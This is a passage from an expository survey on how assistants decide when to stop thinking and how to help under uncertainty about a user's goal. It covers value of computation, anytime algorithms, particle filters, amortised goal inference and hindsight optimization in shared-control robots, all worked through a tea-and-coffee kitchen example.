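Tuisov's proof uses two facts, one completely uncertain but unimportant, and the other nearly certain but important. In the kitchen, the user might be equally likely to prefer either of two mugs, with a loss of 0.2 for choosing the wrong one. There might also be a 5% chance that the user cannot drink the milk the assistant would otherwise add, with a loss of 20 for adding it. Learning which mug the user prefers removes a full bit of uncertainty and is worth 0.1. Learning whether the user can drink the milk removes only 0.29 bits but is worth 1.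 An assistant that tries to reduce its uncertainty as fast as possible would check the mug first.

An observation that reduces uncertainty only slightly has limited value. If a decision can lose at most M, and an observation reduces uncertainty by I (in natural units, where one bit is 0.693), then the observation's one-step value before costs is at most M × √(I/2). With M = 15, the difference between the right and wrong drink, this limit is 2.52 for the first step in the kitchen, just above the true value. For the next step it is 2.38, although the true one-step value is 0. An assistant can therefore use the formula to rule out observations that would reduce uncertainty very little, but not to identify the ones worth making.

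### Protos and the ventilator decision

Protos, the medical program that weighed further computation against delay, applied these ideas to its own unfinished calculations. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) illustrates the method with a 75-year-old woman in intensive care who suddenly has difficulty breathing. She may be in mild distress or in respiratory failure, and the program has to recommend whether to put her on a mechanical ventilator. If she is in failure and goes untreated, her heart may stop. If she is only in mild distress and is put on the ventilator, doctors may take a long time to wean her off it, and she could die of pneumonia in the meantime. The values of these outcomes determine the action threshold, p*.

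Protos needs time to work through a large network of medical causes and effects. Horvitz and colleagues use φ for the probability of respiratory failure that Protos would report if it could finish. Until then, φ is unknown, so Protos keeps a probability distribution over the values φ might take.

If the program has to act at once, it should use the mean of this distribution. The expected value of each action is linear in the probability of failure, so the spread around the mean doesn't affect which action is better now. It does affect whether to keep computing. Suppose a kitchen assistant is still computing the probability that the user wants tea, and the mean of its estimates is 0.6. If the final answer must lie between 0.55 and 0.65, tea is the right choice throughout that range, so more computation won't change the choice. If the answer could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8, finishing the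 computation might show that coffee is better.

Horvitz and colleagues define the expected value of perfect computation as the gain from finishing the calculation instantly. If every answer between 0.4 and 0.8 is equally likely, coffee has a 1/4 chance of being the more probable drink, and switching to it would then gain 1.5 on average. The expected value of perfect computation is therefore 0.375. Real computation takes time, so the program must estimate the gain from a limited amount of further work, minus the loss from delay. To do this, it has to predict how its distribution over φ might change.

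Protos makes this prediction from upper and lower bounds on φ. The bounded conditioning algorithm splits the network into many simpler subproblems and solves the most probable ones first, and each solution tightens the bounds. Protos treats all values between the bounds as equally likely. It uses earlier tests to estimate roughly how fast the gap shrinks, but it can't predict where the narrower interval will lie, so it considers every possible position. For each one, it calculates the new midpoint and finds the action it would then choose. If the average improvement outweighs the loss from delay, Protos computes for a little longer and repeats the check. Otherwise, it stops and recommends the best action at the current midpoint.

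The researchers tested the inference algorithm on a network of 37 intensive-care variables, which one splitting method divides into 144 subproblems. On a computer with a 17-megahertz processor, the gap between the bounds halved about every 36 seconds and was about 0.25 after 72 seconds. For the sample cases and values they tried, the program could determine whether φ was above or below p* well before it had computed φ itself. They report that it could obtain a large fraction of the value of perfect computation long before it finished, but they call these results preliminary.

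*Computation and Action Under Bounded Resources* (1990), Horvitz's dissertation, gives more detailed runs. In one breathing case, the upper bound fell below p* after Protos had solved only six of 108 subproblems, so the other 102 could not affect the decision. In another, Horvitz kept the evidence the same but changed the values of the outcomes and the cost of delay. The stopping time rose from 112 to 232 seconds, and the recommendation reversed. A wrong assumption about the patient's interests can therefore affect both how long the program computes and what it recommends.

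The dissertation also discusses a rule that needs less computation. It stops only when one of the bounds crosses p*, so it doesn't have to estimate the value of computation. But it cannot stop before then, even when the delay already does more harm than a wrong decision would on average. It also cannot compare several methods of inference or determine whether an immediate reflex response would be better than any of them.

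Because Protos usually looks only a short way ahead, it may stop too early. If the kitchen assistant's answer lies between 0.4 and 0.8 and the next computation will halve that gap, the new midpoint must lie between 0.5 and 0.7. Tea will then remain at least as good as coffee, so the one-step value is zero. But halving the gap twice could bring the midpoint down to 0.45 and change the decision. Horvitz suggests extending the program's lookahead so that it does not stop when a valuable result is only a few subproblems away.

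### The regress

One objection is that estimating the value of further computation also takes time. A program could try to work out whether that time is well spent, but this would take time too, and so on without end.

Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, raised a related problem in a 1967 passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*. Under the theory, someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π should calculate the digit, even if this costs more than the prize. Savage wondered whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, and suspected that the attempt would lead to paradox. Protos is in a similar position to the gambler. The value of φ follows from things it already knows, so under the strict theory it should not be uncertain about φ at all. To get round this, Good later proposed that the agent imagine an accomplice who knows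 the answer but reveals only part of it. The agent is then uncertain about what the accomplice knows. This makes it coherent to have probabilities about unfinished calculations, but it does not determine how long to spend on them.

Finding the best way to use thinking time can be very hard. Conitzer and Sandholm give the example of a newspaper company with a few hours to improve its delivery routes in several cities. Even if the company can predict exactly how much it would save with each extra hour of computation, finding the best division of time between cities is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. They also consider a prospecting robot with limited time to test possible digging sites. Choosing what to test is at least as hard as the newspaper's problem, even when a single test settles the value of each site. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that choosing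 tests to identify a hidden state, as the robot at the gap has to do, is PSPACE-hard in general, which most computer scientists believe makes it harder than any NP-complete problem. An assistant choosing questions to identify a user's goal faces much the same task.

These are worst-case results, and many particular problems are easier. The newspaper's problem, for example, becomes tractable if each extra hour spent on a city saves less than the hour before. Conitzer and Sandholm say their results show that the policy recommended by decision theory is sometimes infeasible to compute, and that this is not an argument against metareasoning.

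Lin (2015), in *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, considers agents that alternate between planning and acting, such as a Mars rover choosing a route as a sandstorm approaches. Lin concludes that optimal metareasoning, which means finding the best mixture of thinking and acting, is impractical. One theorem shows that it is at most polynomially harder than the planning itself, but the proof constructs the metareasoning problem by running the planner until it finishes, which leaves no planning time to save. The proof also assumes that the agent knows in advance how its planner will progress. Since metareasoning still takes appreciably longer than planning, the agent would also have to decide how to divide its time between the two, and that decision would itself take time, leading to a regress.

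### Cheap estimates and rules computed in advance

The usual reply to the regress is to accept an imperfect answer to the question of how long to think. Horvitz argues in his dissertation that the regress is a threat only if this question is as hard as the original problem, and it need not be. He also points out that a program cannot avoid having a policy on how long to think, since always computing until the answer is complete is itself a policy.

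In some cases, a single formula gives the best time to stop thinking. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, consider a computation whose result is worth 1 - e^(-kt) after t seconds, where k is the rate of improvement and each second of delay subtracts c. The best time to stop is ln(k/c)/k. If k is 0.1 and c is 0.04, this is 9.16 seconds. If c doubles, it falls to 2.23 seconds. Horvitz and Breese allow 0.01 seconds for working out the formula and deduct for that time too. The formula takes no longer for a hard problem than for an easy one, so reasoning about how long to spend on it would save almost nothing. However, the formula depends on a good estimate of k.

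Hay and colleagues added a stopping rule that takes little computation to a program that plays Go on a small board. The program simulates possible games before each move. It stops when its estimate of the value of another simulation falls below a fixed number, and saves the unused simulations for later moves. The fixed number serves as c and reflects what a simulation might be worth later in the game. The researchers set it by trying different values. With an allowance of 10,000 simulations per move, the program won 64% of its games against the standard version. Part of that advantage came from a better choice of which moves to simulate.

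Lin's approximation estimates the value of another round of planning from the effect of the previous round, assuming that the next improvement will be no larger. Lin tested it on an agent crossing a windy grid of 100 by 100 squares. When the agent stayed in place while it planned, the method beat even the best-tuned of the simpler rules at every penalty for planning and acting that Lin tried. It gained little when the wind carried the agent away from its goal during planning. The best policy in that version was to plan for one to three rounds and then move. The agent sometimes planned for longer, drifted into a position it had not seen before, and had to plan again because it had no earlier round on which to base its estimate.

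Lin also tried looking several rounds ahead, which should in principle correct a myopic rule's tendency to stop too early. The results were poor because each prediction relied on earlier ones and the errors accumulated. A longer lookahead helps in the drinks example because the assistant knows exactly how informative each step is. A program that can only estimate how its own computation will progress may do better by reapplying a myopic rule after every round.

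The assistant can also avoid most of the work if its designer does it beforehand. Horvitz describes rules that a designer computes offline, so that the program only has to recognise a few features of its situation and look up what to do. Such rules are less well fitted to each case than a fresh analysis would be, but they cost almost nothing to use. For the drinks example, the designer could store this table:

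| Cost of each step | Serve when the lead reaches |
|---|---|
| Above 2.5 | 0 (serve at once) |
| 0.77 to 2.5 | 1 |
| 0.39 to 0.77 | 2 |
| 0.22 to 0.39 | 3 |

With the table, the assistant only has to count steps and judge how rushed the user is. It needs a different table if the payoffs change, or if the user's steps are more or less informative than 2 to 1.

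## How can an assistant keep a usable guess ready at all times?

The assistant can use a stored table to decide when to serve if nobody interrupts it first. But the user's taxi may come early, and the assistant then has to act on whatever it has worked out so far. If its program produces an answer only when it finishes, the assistant will have no guess to act on.

### Anytime and contract algorithms

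Dean and Boddy (1988), in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, coined the term anytime algorithm for a program that returns an answer whenever someone stops it, and whose answers tend to improve the longer it runs. In their example, a robot beside a conveyor belt has to classify each object and react before the object reaches the end. Objects come out from behind a partition at irregular intervals. The longer the robot analyses an image, the more likely it is to classify the object correctly, but the time it has depends on the belt's speed and on how many other objects are coming. A classifier that always takes four seconds has no answer ready if the robot has only three, and can't use the extra time to improve its answer if the robot has ten.

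A contract algorithm also gives better answers with more time, but its running time must be set at the start. If someone stops it early, it may return nothing useful. Zilberstein's *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms* notes that many AI techniques work this way, and shows how best to run them one after another so that the whole sequence can be interrupted. A simple version doubles the running time each time. Runs of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds end after 1, 3, 7 and 15 seconds. If the user interrupts just before the fifteenth second, the best finished answer comes from the 4-second run, so the assistant has taken almost 15 seconds to give an answer it could have had in 4. With doubling, this ratio stays below four once the first run is complete. An assistant that knows its deadline can avoid the wasted time by running the algorithm once, for the full time available.

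### Performance profiles

A performance profile gives the expected quality of a program's answer after each amount of running time. Designers usually estimate it by running the program on many sample problems. Suppose that a program's answer after t seconds is worth 10(1 - 2⁻ᵗ), minus 1 for each second of delay.

| Seconds | Quality of the answer | Quality minus delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 |
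| 2 | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| 2.8 | 8.56 | 5.76 |
| 4 | 9.38 | 5.38 |
| 10 | 9.99 | -0.01 |

The best time to stop is when the marginal gain, the rate at which quality is still rising, has fallen to the rate of loss from delay. Here the marginal gain is 10 × ln 2 × 2⁻ᵗ per second, which falls to 1, the loss per second, at about 2.8 seconds. If the assistant waited ten seconds for its answer to converge, the delay would cancel the entire benefit. If the loss were only 0.5 per second, the assistant should run the program for exactly one second longer, because the marginal gain halves every second.

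Profiles also help an assistant divide its time between several problems. Dean and Boddy give each slice of processor time to the problem whose answer would improve most, and prove that this works well when every profile shows diminishing returns. Suppose the kitchen assistant has three seconds to work out which drink and which mug the user wants. The drink has the profile above, and the mug has a profile a quarter as high. The assistant should spend the first two seconds on the drink alone. By then, the marginal gain from working on the drink has fallen to that of the mug, so the assistant should split the last second equally between them.

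Dividing time between programs is harder when one uses another's output, as when an assistant infers a goal and then plans how to help with it. More time on the inference leaves less for the plan, but a good plan for the wrong goal helps little. *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) surveys methods for controlling systems built from several anytime algorithms.

### Checking progress

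A profile describes the average run, and the run in progress may be going much better or worse. Watching also has a profile in the drinks example, where serving the more probable drink after zero to five steps is worth 2.5, 5, 5, 6.11, 6.11 and 6.85. For the patient user, whose c is 0.5, the best fixed number of steps is three, for a net value of 4.61. Waiting for a lead of two has a net value of 5.2, which is 0.59 higher because the assistant checks the evidence along the way and stops early when it is clear. For the user in a hurry, checking gains nothing because the best fixed number of steps is one and the best rule also serves after one step.

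Checking progress during a run is called monitoring, and it may have a cost. Suppose the kitchen assistant records the user on video and has to pay for each analysis of the recording. A lead of two can appear only after an even number of steps, so the assistant needs an analysis after every second step, or 1.8 analyses on average. The plan with three fixed steps needs one analysis, at the end. For the patient user, monitoring is therefore the better plan if each analysis costs less than about 0.74.

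Eric Hansen and Shlomo Zilberstein worked out a general method for this choice in 2001. It uses past runs to estimate how probable each future quality is, given the current quality and the time elapsed. It then works backwards from the last possible moment to calculate, for every combination of quality and time, how long the program should run before the next check and when it should stop. Lin describes the method as non-myopic, so it can account for later improvements even after a stretch with none.

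*Learning When to Quit* (Sung, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez, 2021) tested a version of this method on simulated robots. The planners first find any path that avoids the obstacles, then keep shortening it for as long as they run. Recent progress predicts later progress poorly because the length often falls in jumps, such as when the planner finds a narrow gap in a wall and no longer has to go around it.

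The researchers divided each run into 200 time steps and used 4,500 earlier runs to estimate how path quality changes from one step to the next. They also trained a recurrent neural network, which reads the whole history of the run, to imitate the best stopping time. Training examples were easy to make because the best stopping time is clear once a run is complete. The results for one of their three planners show how much the time penalty matters. Scores combine path quality with this penalty, and higher is better.

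| Stopping rule | Quality counts four times as much as time | Time counts four times as much as quality |
|---|---|---|
| Best time in hindsight | 0.677 | 0.096 |
| Recurrent network | 0.670 | 0.074 |
| Estimated transition model | 0.663 | 0.031 |
| Same time for every problem | 0.575 | 0.072 |
| Same quality for every problem | 0.634 | -0.283 |

Both learned rules came close to the best possible result when quality mattered more than time. When time mattered more, the network was no better than using a fixed time, within the margin of error, and the transition model was clearly worse, partly because it needed a separate estimate for each combination of features. Adding how fast the path was improving and how long it had gone without improving made the transition model's predictions much more accurate. But fitting it then took more than a day, compared with 11 seconds when it used only time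 and quality.

### Several plans and one deadline

Sometimes an assistant has several possible plans but no time to work them all out. *Effort Allocation for Deadline-Aware Task and Motion Planning* (Sung, Shperberg and colleagues, 2024) is about a robot that has a list of outline plans, such as different routes through an office building. The robot does not know how long it will take to work out the exact movements for each plan, or to carry them out. It has to choose which plan to work on next to have the best chance of finishing before the deadline.

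In their small example, the robot has five time steps for planning and moving together. One plan has a single action, whose movements take three steps to work out. The robot then has a 1/2 chance of being able to carry them out in time. Two other plans share a first action, which has a 1/2 chance of needing only one step of planning. If the robot starts with the single-action plan, it succeeds half the time, because a failure leaves too little time to try another plan. If it first spends one step planning the shared action, it can switch to the single-action plan when that step doesn't go well and still have enough time for that plan. This raises its success rate to 56%.

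Sung and colleagues prove that finding the best allocation is NP-hard, even if the robot knows how long every movement will take. Their approximate method, DP_Rerun, calculates a schedule and then recalculates it after every time step. On five small test problems it succeeded in 67% to 94% of runs, close behind a much slower search. On two of them, recalculating roughly doubled the success rate, from about a third of runs to about two thirds. In two larger simulations, one of navigation and one of moving objects, DP_Rerun met the deadline in 48% and 53% of runs. A simple rule that always works on the plan with the shortest average time met it in 43% and 48%, but 100 runs are too few to show that the difference is real. The slower search met it in only 25% and 15%, despite averaging 21 and 45 seconds of computation.

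An assistant that is unsure of the goal faces a similar choice, because time spent planning how to make tea does not help if the user wants coffee. It also has to judge how likely each goal is, and it may not have finished doing so when the deadline comes.

### A belief from unfinished work

An unfinished computation can already support a probability. Horvitz and Klein (1995), in *Reasoning, Metareasoning, and Mathematical Truth*, show this for a program that tests whether a conclusion follows from its premises by searching for a counterexample. The longer the search goes on without finding one, the more probable it is that the conclusion follows. Suppose that half of all such claims are true, and that for false claims the program finds a counterexample in the first half of its search 80% of the time. If it has found none by the halfway point, the probability that the claim is true is

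0.5 / (0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.833

Horvitz and Klein estimate the two inputs from earlier runs of the program, then use the value of computation to decide whether to keep searching or act on the current probability.

A particle filter does something similar for goals. It represents the belief as a set of weighted guesses, called particles, each a specific hypothesis about what the user is doing. When the user takes a step, the filter updates the weights by Bayes' rule. At any moment, the assistant can add up the weights of the tea guesses to get its belief that the goal is tea. After many steps, a few guesses usually carry nearly all the weight. The filter then resamples by drawing a new set of guesses in proportion to their weights, which replaces poor guesses with copies of good ones.

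More guesses make the belief more accurate, with diminishing returns. If the right probability is 0.5 and the filter draws its guesses at random, the typical error is 0.1 with 25 guesses and 0.05 with 100, so halving the error takes four times as many guesses. An error of 0.1 is enough to make an assistant take an irreversible action too early.

Most of the computation usually goes into working out how probable each step is under each guess. Suppose there are 20 possible goals and the assistant watches 30 steps. Planning afresh for every goal after every step would take 600 searches. The algorithm of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues extends a partial plan only when the user has gone past the end of it. With one guess per goal, it would need 20 short searches at the start and a few more later. It assumes that the user also plans in stretches, so a user who changes their mind partway through a stretch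 will look for a while like someone making mistakes.

Too few guesses make the belief imprecise and can also eliminate a possible goal permanently. The two-drink example shows how, although with only two drinks the assistant can calculate the belief exactly and doesn't need a particle filter. Suppose tea has a lead of four, so that coffee has a probability of 1/17, and the filter resamples ten guesses. The chance that none of the ten is a coffee guess is (16/17)¹⁰, or 55%. If that happens, the belief in tea becomes 1 and stays there even if the user's next ten steps all suit coffee, because there is no coffee guess left whose weight could grow. With 100 guesses, the chance of losing coffee this way is 0.2%.

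With more goals, the right one may be missing from the start. If 20 goals are equally probable and the filter draws 20 guesses at random, it leaves out the true goal 36% of the time. If the list is short enough, the designer can prevent this by giving each goal at least one guess at the start. The designer can also add a few fresh guesses now and then, but each one takes computation and most will be wrong.

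### Doing the work in training

In amortised inference, a designer trains a neural network to produce a belief about the user's goal directly from what the user has done. Most of the computation happens once, during training, so each later use is fast. *MindZero* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trained small language models this way. After each of the user's actions, the model lists several possible goals and gives each a probability.

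The training data contain no labels for the true goals. Instead, a planner or a large language model estimates how probable the person's actions would be under each goal on the list, and the model earns the reward

Σ qᵢ log[P(actions | goalᵢ) × P(goalᵢ)] - Σ qᵢ log qᵢ

where qᵢ is the probability the model gives to goal i. The first sum is higher when the model favours plausible goals that explain the actions. The second term, known as entropy, is higher when the model spreads its probabilities over several goals. After one tea step in the kitchen, the product in brackets is 1/3 for tea and 1/6 for coffee. A model that puts all its probability on tea earns -1.10, and one that splits it equally earns -0.75. The highest possible reward, -0.69, goes to a model that gives tea 2/3 and coffee 1/3, which is the belief that Bayes' rule gives. Without the entropy term, the model would earn most by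 putting everything on tea.

Without the prior, P(goalᵢ), a model could get a high reward by listing every object in the house as part of the goal, since that goal would explain almost anything the person picked up.

Zhang and colleagues tested the models as helpers in a simulated household, where a helper could, for example, fetch some of the things a person needed to set a table. The results table shows how much faster the person worked with helpers based on different variants of the same small model, Qwen3-4B.

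| Model | Gain in speed |
|---|---|
| Before training | 2.3% |
| After training | 19.1% |
| Trained without an estimate of P(goal) | 17.0% |
| Trained to give only one guess | 10.3% |
| Trained without the entropy term | 5.2% |

Training hardly changed how much computation the model used per task. Limiting the model to one guess cut computation by a third but also cut the gain nearly in half. Early in a task, several goals fit what the person has done, so a helper with one guess often commits to the wrong one. Removing the entropy term did more harm, as the tea and coffee arithmetic would suggest, because the model became too confident too soon.

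A much larger general-purpose model, Gemini-3-Flash, reached 17.7% in the same household with its reasoning mode off. In a simpler grid world, where the person moves coloured blocks, two trained models gained 23.0% and 24.5%, while Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.2 gained nothing. The general-purpose models' predictions kept changing, so the helper kept changing direction and never picked anything up. The comparison is not quite fair, because only the trained models' instructions included the fact that the person always picks up the nearer block first.

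The researchers also ran the household test with 12 human participants. The trained model increased their speed by 19.7%, compared with 2.6% for the same model before training and 23.4% for Gemini-3-Flash. The standard errors for the trained model and Gemini-3-Flash are about six percentage points, so the study is too small to rank those two, but it suggests that the training carried over from simulated people to real ones.

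A trained network of this kind is closer to a very short contract algorithm than to an anytime one. It returns nothing until its single pass finishes, and extra time would not improve the answer. The assistant still has a guess ready at all times if it keeps the latest belief until the network produces the next one. If it has time to spare, it could use the network's list of goals as the starting guesses for a particle filter.

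### Misleading profiles

Every profile and trained stopping rule comes from past problems, and a new problem may be different. Horsch and Poole (1999), in *Estimating the Value of Computation in Flexible Information Refinement*, studied a program that starts with a crude policy and refines it step by step. They ran it on 100 small random problems and fitted a formula that predicts the value of the best policy from the program's progress so far. They then used the formula to decide how long to refine policies for larger maze problems. In the case they show in detail, it was best to stop after 3 refinements, but the formula gave 10. A second formula, fitted to smaller mazes, gave 6, so training on problems more like the new one reduced the error but did not remove it. For two mazes in which the best policy was worth 1, the highest value possible, the first formula's final estimates were 1.07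 and 1.08.

The robot planners in *Learning When to Quit* had a related problem. To compare runs on different maps, the stopping rule needs a measure of how close the current path is to the shortest one, but the shortest path's length is unknown for a new map. The researchers trained a network to predict that length from a picture of the map. Using the straight-line distance to the target instead lowered the average score from 0.58 to 0.39 on one group of maps and from 0.65 to 0.40 on another. On a third group, where the straight line was closer to the true length, the score fell only from 0.66 to 0.60.

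Goal inference is harder to monitor than path planning. A planner can measure the length of its current path and is unsure only of how much shorter it could be, but an assistant can't measure the quality of its current belief without knowing the goal. Confidence is a poor substitute, because the particle filter that has lost all its coffee guesses assigns all its probability to tea, and a rule that stops when confidence is high would stop even if the person wanted coffee. The reward used to train MindZero doesn't solve the problem either, since it measures how well a goal explains the person's actions, and filling the kettle fits tea and coffee equally well.

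A path planner can also keep the best path it has found so far, so its answer never gets worse. Dean and Boddy assume this steady improvement in most of their analysis. A belief about a user's goal improves on average, but it can get worse in a particular case. One tea drinker in three takes a first step that suits coffee, which leaves the assistant further from the truth than before. The assistant can't go back to its earlier belief, because it can't tell which of the two was better.

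Once users have revealed what they wanted, a designer can measure the quality of the assistant's past beliefs and build a profile from those measurements. For the current user, whose goal is still unknown, the assistant can run two particle filters on the same observations, each with its own random guesses. If the filters give very different probabilities, the assistant needs more computation. If both give tea a probability of about 0.5, more computation is unlikely to help and the assistant needs more evidence. But the filters share one list of goals and one model of the user, so if the user wants hot chocolate and it isn't on the list, both may well favor the same wrong drink.

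## What help is useful whichever goal turns out to be right?

An assistant that cannot tell whether the user wants tea or coffee, or whose list leaves out hot chocolate, can still put the kettle on, because all three drinks need hot water. Suppose the water takes two steps to boil, the assistant can watch the user meanwhile, and the values of 10 and -5 already allow for those two steps. If the assistant watches until one drink leads by two and only then starts the kettle, the patient user, whose c is 0.5, gets the same 5.2 as before. If it starts the kettle straight away, the first two observations are free, because the user would have had to wait for the water anyway. The assistant still needs 3.6 steps on average to see a lead of two, but only 1.6 of them add to the delay:

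7 - 0.5 × 1.6 = 6.2

The user in a hurry, whose c is 1, gains even more. There is a 5/9 chance that both free observations favour the same drink, in which case serving it is worth 7. Otherwise the drinks are tied, and the assistant takes one more step and gets 4 with c deducted, the same as it would without the kettle. The average is 5.67. The hurried user gets the right drink 74% of the time instead of 67%, because the kettle lets the assistant gather evidence that previously wasn't worth gathering.

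Starting the kettle early has downsides, such as wasted electricity if the user wants nothing. It is still worth doing if they add up to less than 1 for the patient user or 1.67 for the hurried one.

### Predict-then-act and blending

An assistant that uses predict-then-act identifies the drink before it touches the kettle. It gives no help until the probability of one goal passes a threshold, and then helps with that goal as if it were certain. The assistant that gets 5.2 works this way, with a threshold of 0.8. The method gets slower as the list of goals grows. Ten equally probable drinks each start at 0.1, so none will reach 0.8 for some time, even though all ten need hot water.

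Robots that share control with a person often use a softer version. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, describe it as a weighted average of two commands:

robot's movement = (1 - α) × user's command + α × robot's own plan

If α is 0, the user has full control, and if α is 1, the robot does. Suppose the user pushes the joystick to move an arm 4 centimetres to the left, while the robot plans to move it 4 centimetres to the right. The arm moves 2 centimetres to the left if α is 0.25, and stays where it is if α is 0.5. *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation* proposes that α should depend on the robot's confidence in its prediction of the goal. After a user study, Dragan and Srinivasa concluded that it should also depend on the robot's confidence in the user, and on who the user is.

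Blending lets a robot give some help when it is only slightly confident about the user's goal. But the formula still uses a plan for only the most probable goal, so the robot can contribute little when three goals are equally probable.

### Hindsight optimization

Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, use the whole belief instead. Their subject is shared autonomy, in which a person and a machine act together towards the person's goal, here by steering the same robot arm. For each possible goal, the robot calculates the cost-to-go of each action, which is the total cost of taking that action now and then pursuing that goal in the best way. It multiplies each cost by the probability of the goal, adds up the results, and takes the action with the lowest total:

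expected cost of an action = Σ P(goal) × cost-to-go of the action for that goal

Suppose a kitchen robot has to spend two steps at the kettle and one step fetching either the tea or the coffee, in any order. If it fetches the wrong one, fetching the right one takes another step. After the user's first step towards tea, the robot assigns a probability of 0.667 to the user wanting tea, and it compares its options by the total number of steps until the drink is ready.

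| First action | If the user wants tea | If the user wants coffee | Expected steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start on the kettle | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Fetch the tea | 3 | 4 | 3.33 |
| Fetch the coffee | 4 | 3 | 3.67 |
| Wait | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Boiling water is the best action whenever the robot is less than certain of the user's goal. This follows from the costs, so nobody had to tell the robot that boiling water is a preparatory step the goals share.

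Hindsight optimization assumes that the user will reveal the goal at the next step, so it needs only one ordinary plan for each goal instead of one for every possible belief about the goal.

Javdani and colleagues adapted the method to a robot arm in several ways. A user who wants a cup will accept any good grip on it, so the cost-to-go for an object is the cost for its easiest grip. To calculate that cost, the robot assumes that the user will stop steering and let it finish alone. This is false, but it lets the robot calculate the cost without modeling how the user steers. The method also penalizes the robot for departing from the user's current command. The robot updates its belief about the goal from the user's commands alone, because counting its own movements as evidence would make it more confident in whichever goal it was already moving towards.

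Assuming that the goal is about to become clear makes plans look shorter than they are. If the kitchen robot's belief is 0.5, it estimates that a plan starting with the kettle will take 3 steps. But if the user gives no further clue, the belief will still be 0.5 when the water is hot, so the robot will fetch the wrong item half the time and take 3.5 steps on average.

Waiting can look better than it is for the same reason. In the original drinks example, serving tea is worth 15p - 5, while hindsight optimization values one step of waiting at 10 - c, as if the assistant were sure to serve the right drink afterwards. It makes this assumption at every step, so the assistant waits until p is above 1 - c/15. For the patient user, this requires a lead of five, which takes about 14 steps on average and has a net value of 2.5, no better than a guess at the start. For the user in a hurry, it requires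 a lead of four and has a net value of -1.47, which is worse than serving nothing. Hindsight optimization is therefore much better suited to help that builds up in small, reversible movements than to a single final commitment. For that, the assistant needs one of the stopping rules that account for all the waiting still to come.

The method also never gathers information on purpose. It assumes the goal is about to become known anyway, so asking a question would have no value. Javdani and colleagues accept this for a robot arm because the user steers all the time, which keeps providing evidence without the robot asking. They also expect that users would find constant questions frustrating. In some tasks the assumption is true. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac extend the method to a person and a robot choosing their actions together, and show that the method is exact if the person's first action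 is enough to identify the goal.

### Goals that pull in different directions

Some goals have no shared first step. Suppose the tea is three steps to the robot's left and the coffee is three steps to its right. If the robot takes a step towards the tea, the whole trip will take 3 steps if the user wants tea and 5 if the user wants coffee. If it waits for one step, the trip will take 4 either way. When tea and coffee are equally likely, every option averages 4 steps, so no first move is better than waiting.

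After the user takes one step towards the tea, hindsight optimization gives an estimate of 3.67 steps on average if the robot moves left, so the robot sets off. But one time in three, the user wants coffee. If the robot learns nothing more on the way, it finds this out only when it reaches the tea, and needs 9 steps in all to get the coffee. The true average is therefore 5 steps. A question that took one step to ask and answer would reduce the average to 4, but a robot using hindsight optimization would not ask it.

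The penalty for overriding the user makes the robot arm more cautious than this. Take movement along a single line, with tea in one direction and coffee in the other. Let u be the user's command, a the arm's actual movement, and k the amount by which each unit of movement towards the right drink lowers the remaining cost. The robot minimises

(a - u)² - k × a × (2p - 1)

where p is the probability of tea. The minimum is at a = u + k(2p - 1)/2. At a belief of 0.5, the arm simply follows the user. At 0.667 the robot adds a push of k/6 towards the tea, and at certainty a push of k/2. This is much like blending, with help that grows in proportion to confidence, although the designer has not specified any α. If both drinks are straight ahead, moving forward lowers the cost for either goal, so the robot adds the full k/2 at every belief. Javdani and colleagues illustrate the same contrast with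 a robot hand that starts either between two objects or behind both.

When goals conflict, it also matters whether an action leaves the other goal achievable. Suppose a shortcut would get the tea ready one step sooner but use up the milk needed for coffee. For the patient user, the shortcut gains 0.5 if the goal is tea and loses 10 if it is coffee. It is worth taking only when the odds on tea are better than 20 to 1, which requires a lead of five.

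*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) compares two ways for an assistant to act on its beliefs about the user's goal in puzzles with locked doors and keys. One assistant chooses the action with the lowest expected cost. The other picks one goal at random, in proportion to its probability, and follows the best plan for it. In some puzzles, the quickest plan for the most probable goal made another goal unreachable. The expected-cost assistant kept both probable goals within reach, while the random one sometimes did not. But in one puzzle where the goal inference was wrong, the expected-cost assistant failed, and the random one sometimes helped because it picked the goal that the inference had underweighted.

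An agent's objective can explicitly include keeping possible goals within reach. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) studies a setting where a person either does nothing or reveals the entire goal in a single turn. It shows that an agent in this setting should trade off expected reward under its current belief against its ability to pursue the goals the person might later reveal.

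### Grasping, feeding and gift-wrapping

Javdani and colleagues compared hindsight optimization with blending in a study of 10 people experienced with robots. Each participant used two joysticks to steer a robot arm to a canteen, a block and a cup on a table, and picked up each object once with each system. Half used blending first. Both systems predicted the goal the same way, but the blending system's confidence depended on how close the robot's hand was to the nearest possible grip, and was zero beyond a set distance. Blending therefore gave no help at the start of a movement, while hindsight optimization started moving the arm towards the objects at once.

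People picked up the objects significantly faster with hindsight optimization than with blending (p = 0.006) and used the joysticks less (p = 0.021). They noticed that they were faster, but they felt less in control. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their willingness to use hindsight optimization at 4.1 and blending at 4.9. When they compared the two directly, from 1 for blending to 7 for hindsight optimization, the average was 2.9. Neither preference result was statistically significant, so the study is only tentative evidence that people leaned towards the slower system. The researchers had predicted the opposite, because earlier studies had found that people were willing to give up control for speed.

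The 2017 paper by Javdani, Admoni and colleagues reports two further studies. In the first, 23 people steered a robot arm to pick up bites of food. It was hard to predict which bite a person wanted until the fork had nearly reached it, so the predict-then-act system helped only 31% of the time and took 29.4 seconds on average to reach its confidence threshold. Hindsight optimization could start helping at once, because the fork has to move towards the plate whichever bite the person wants. People finished faster with it and steered less.

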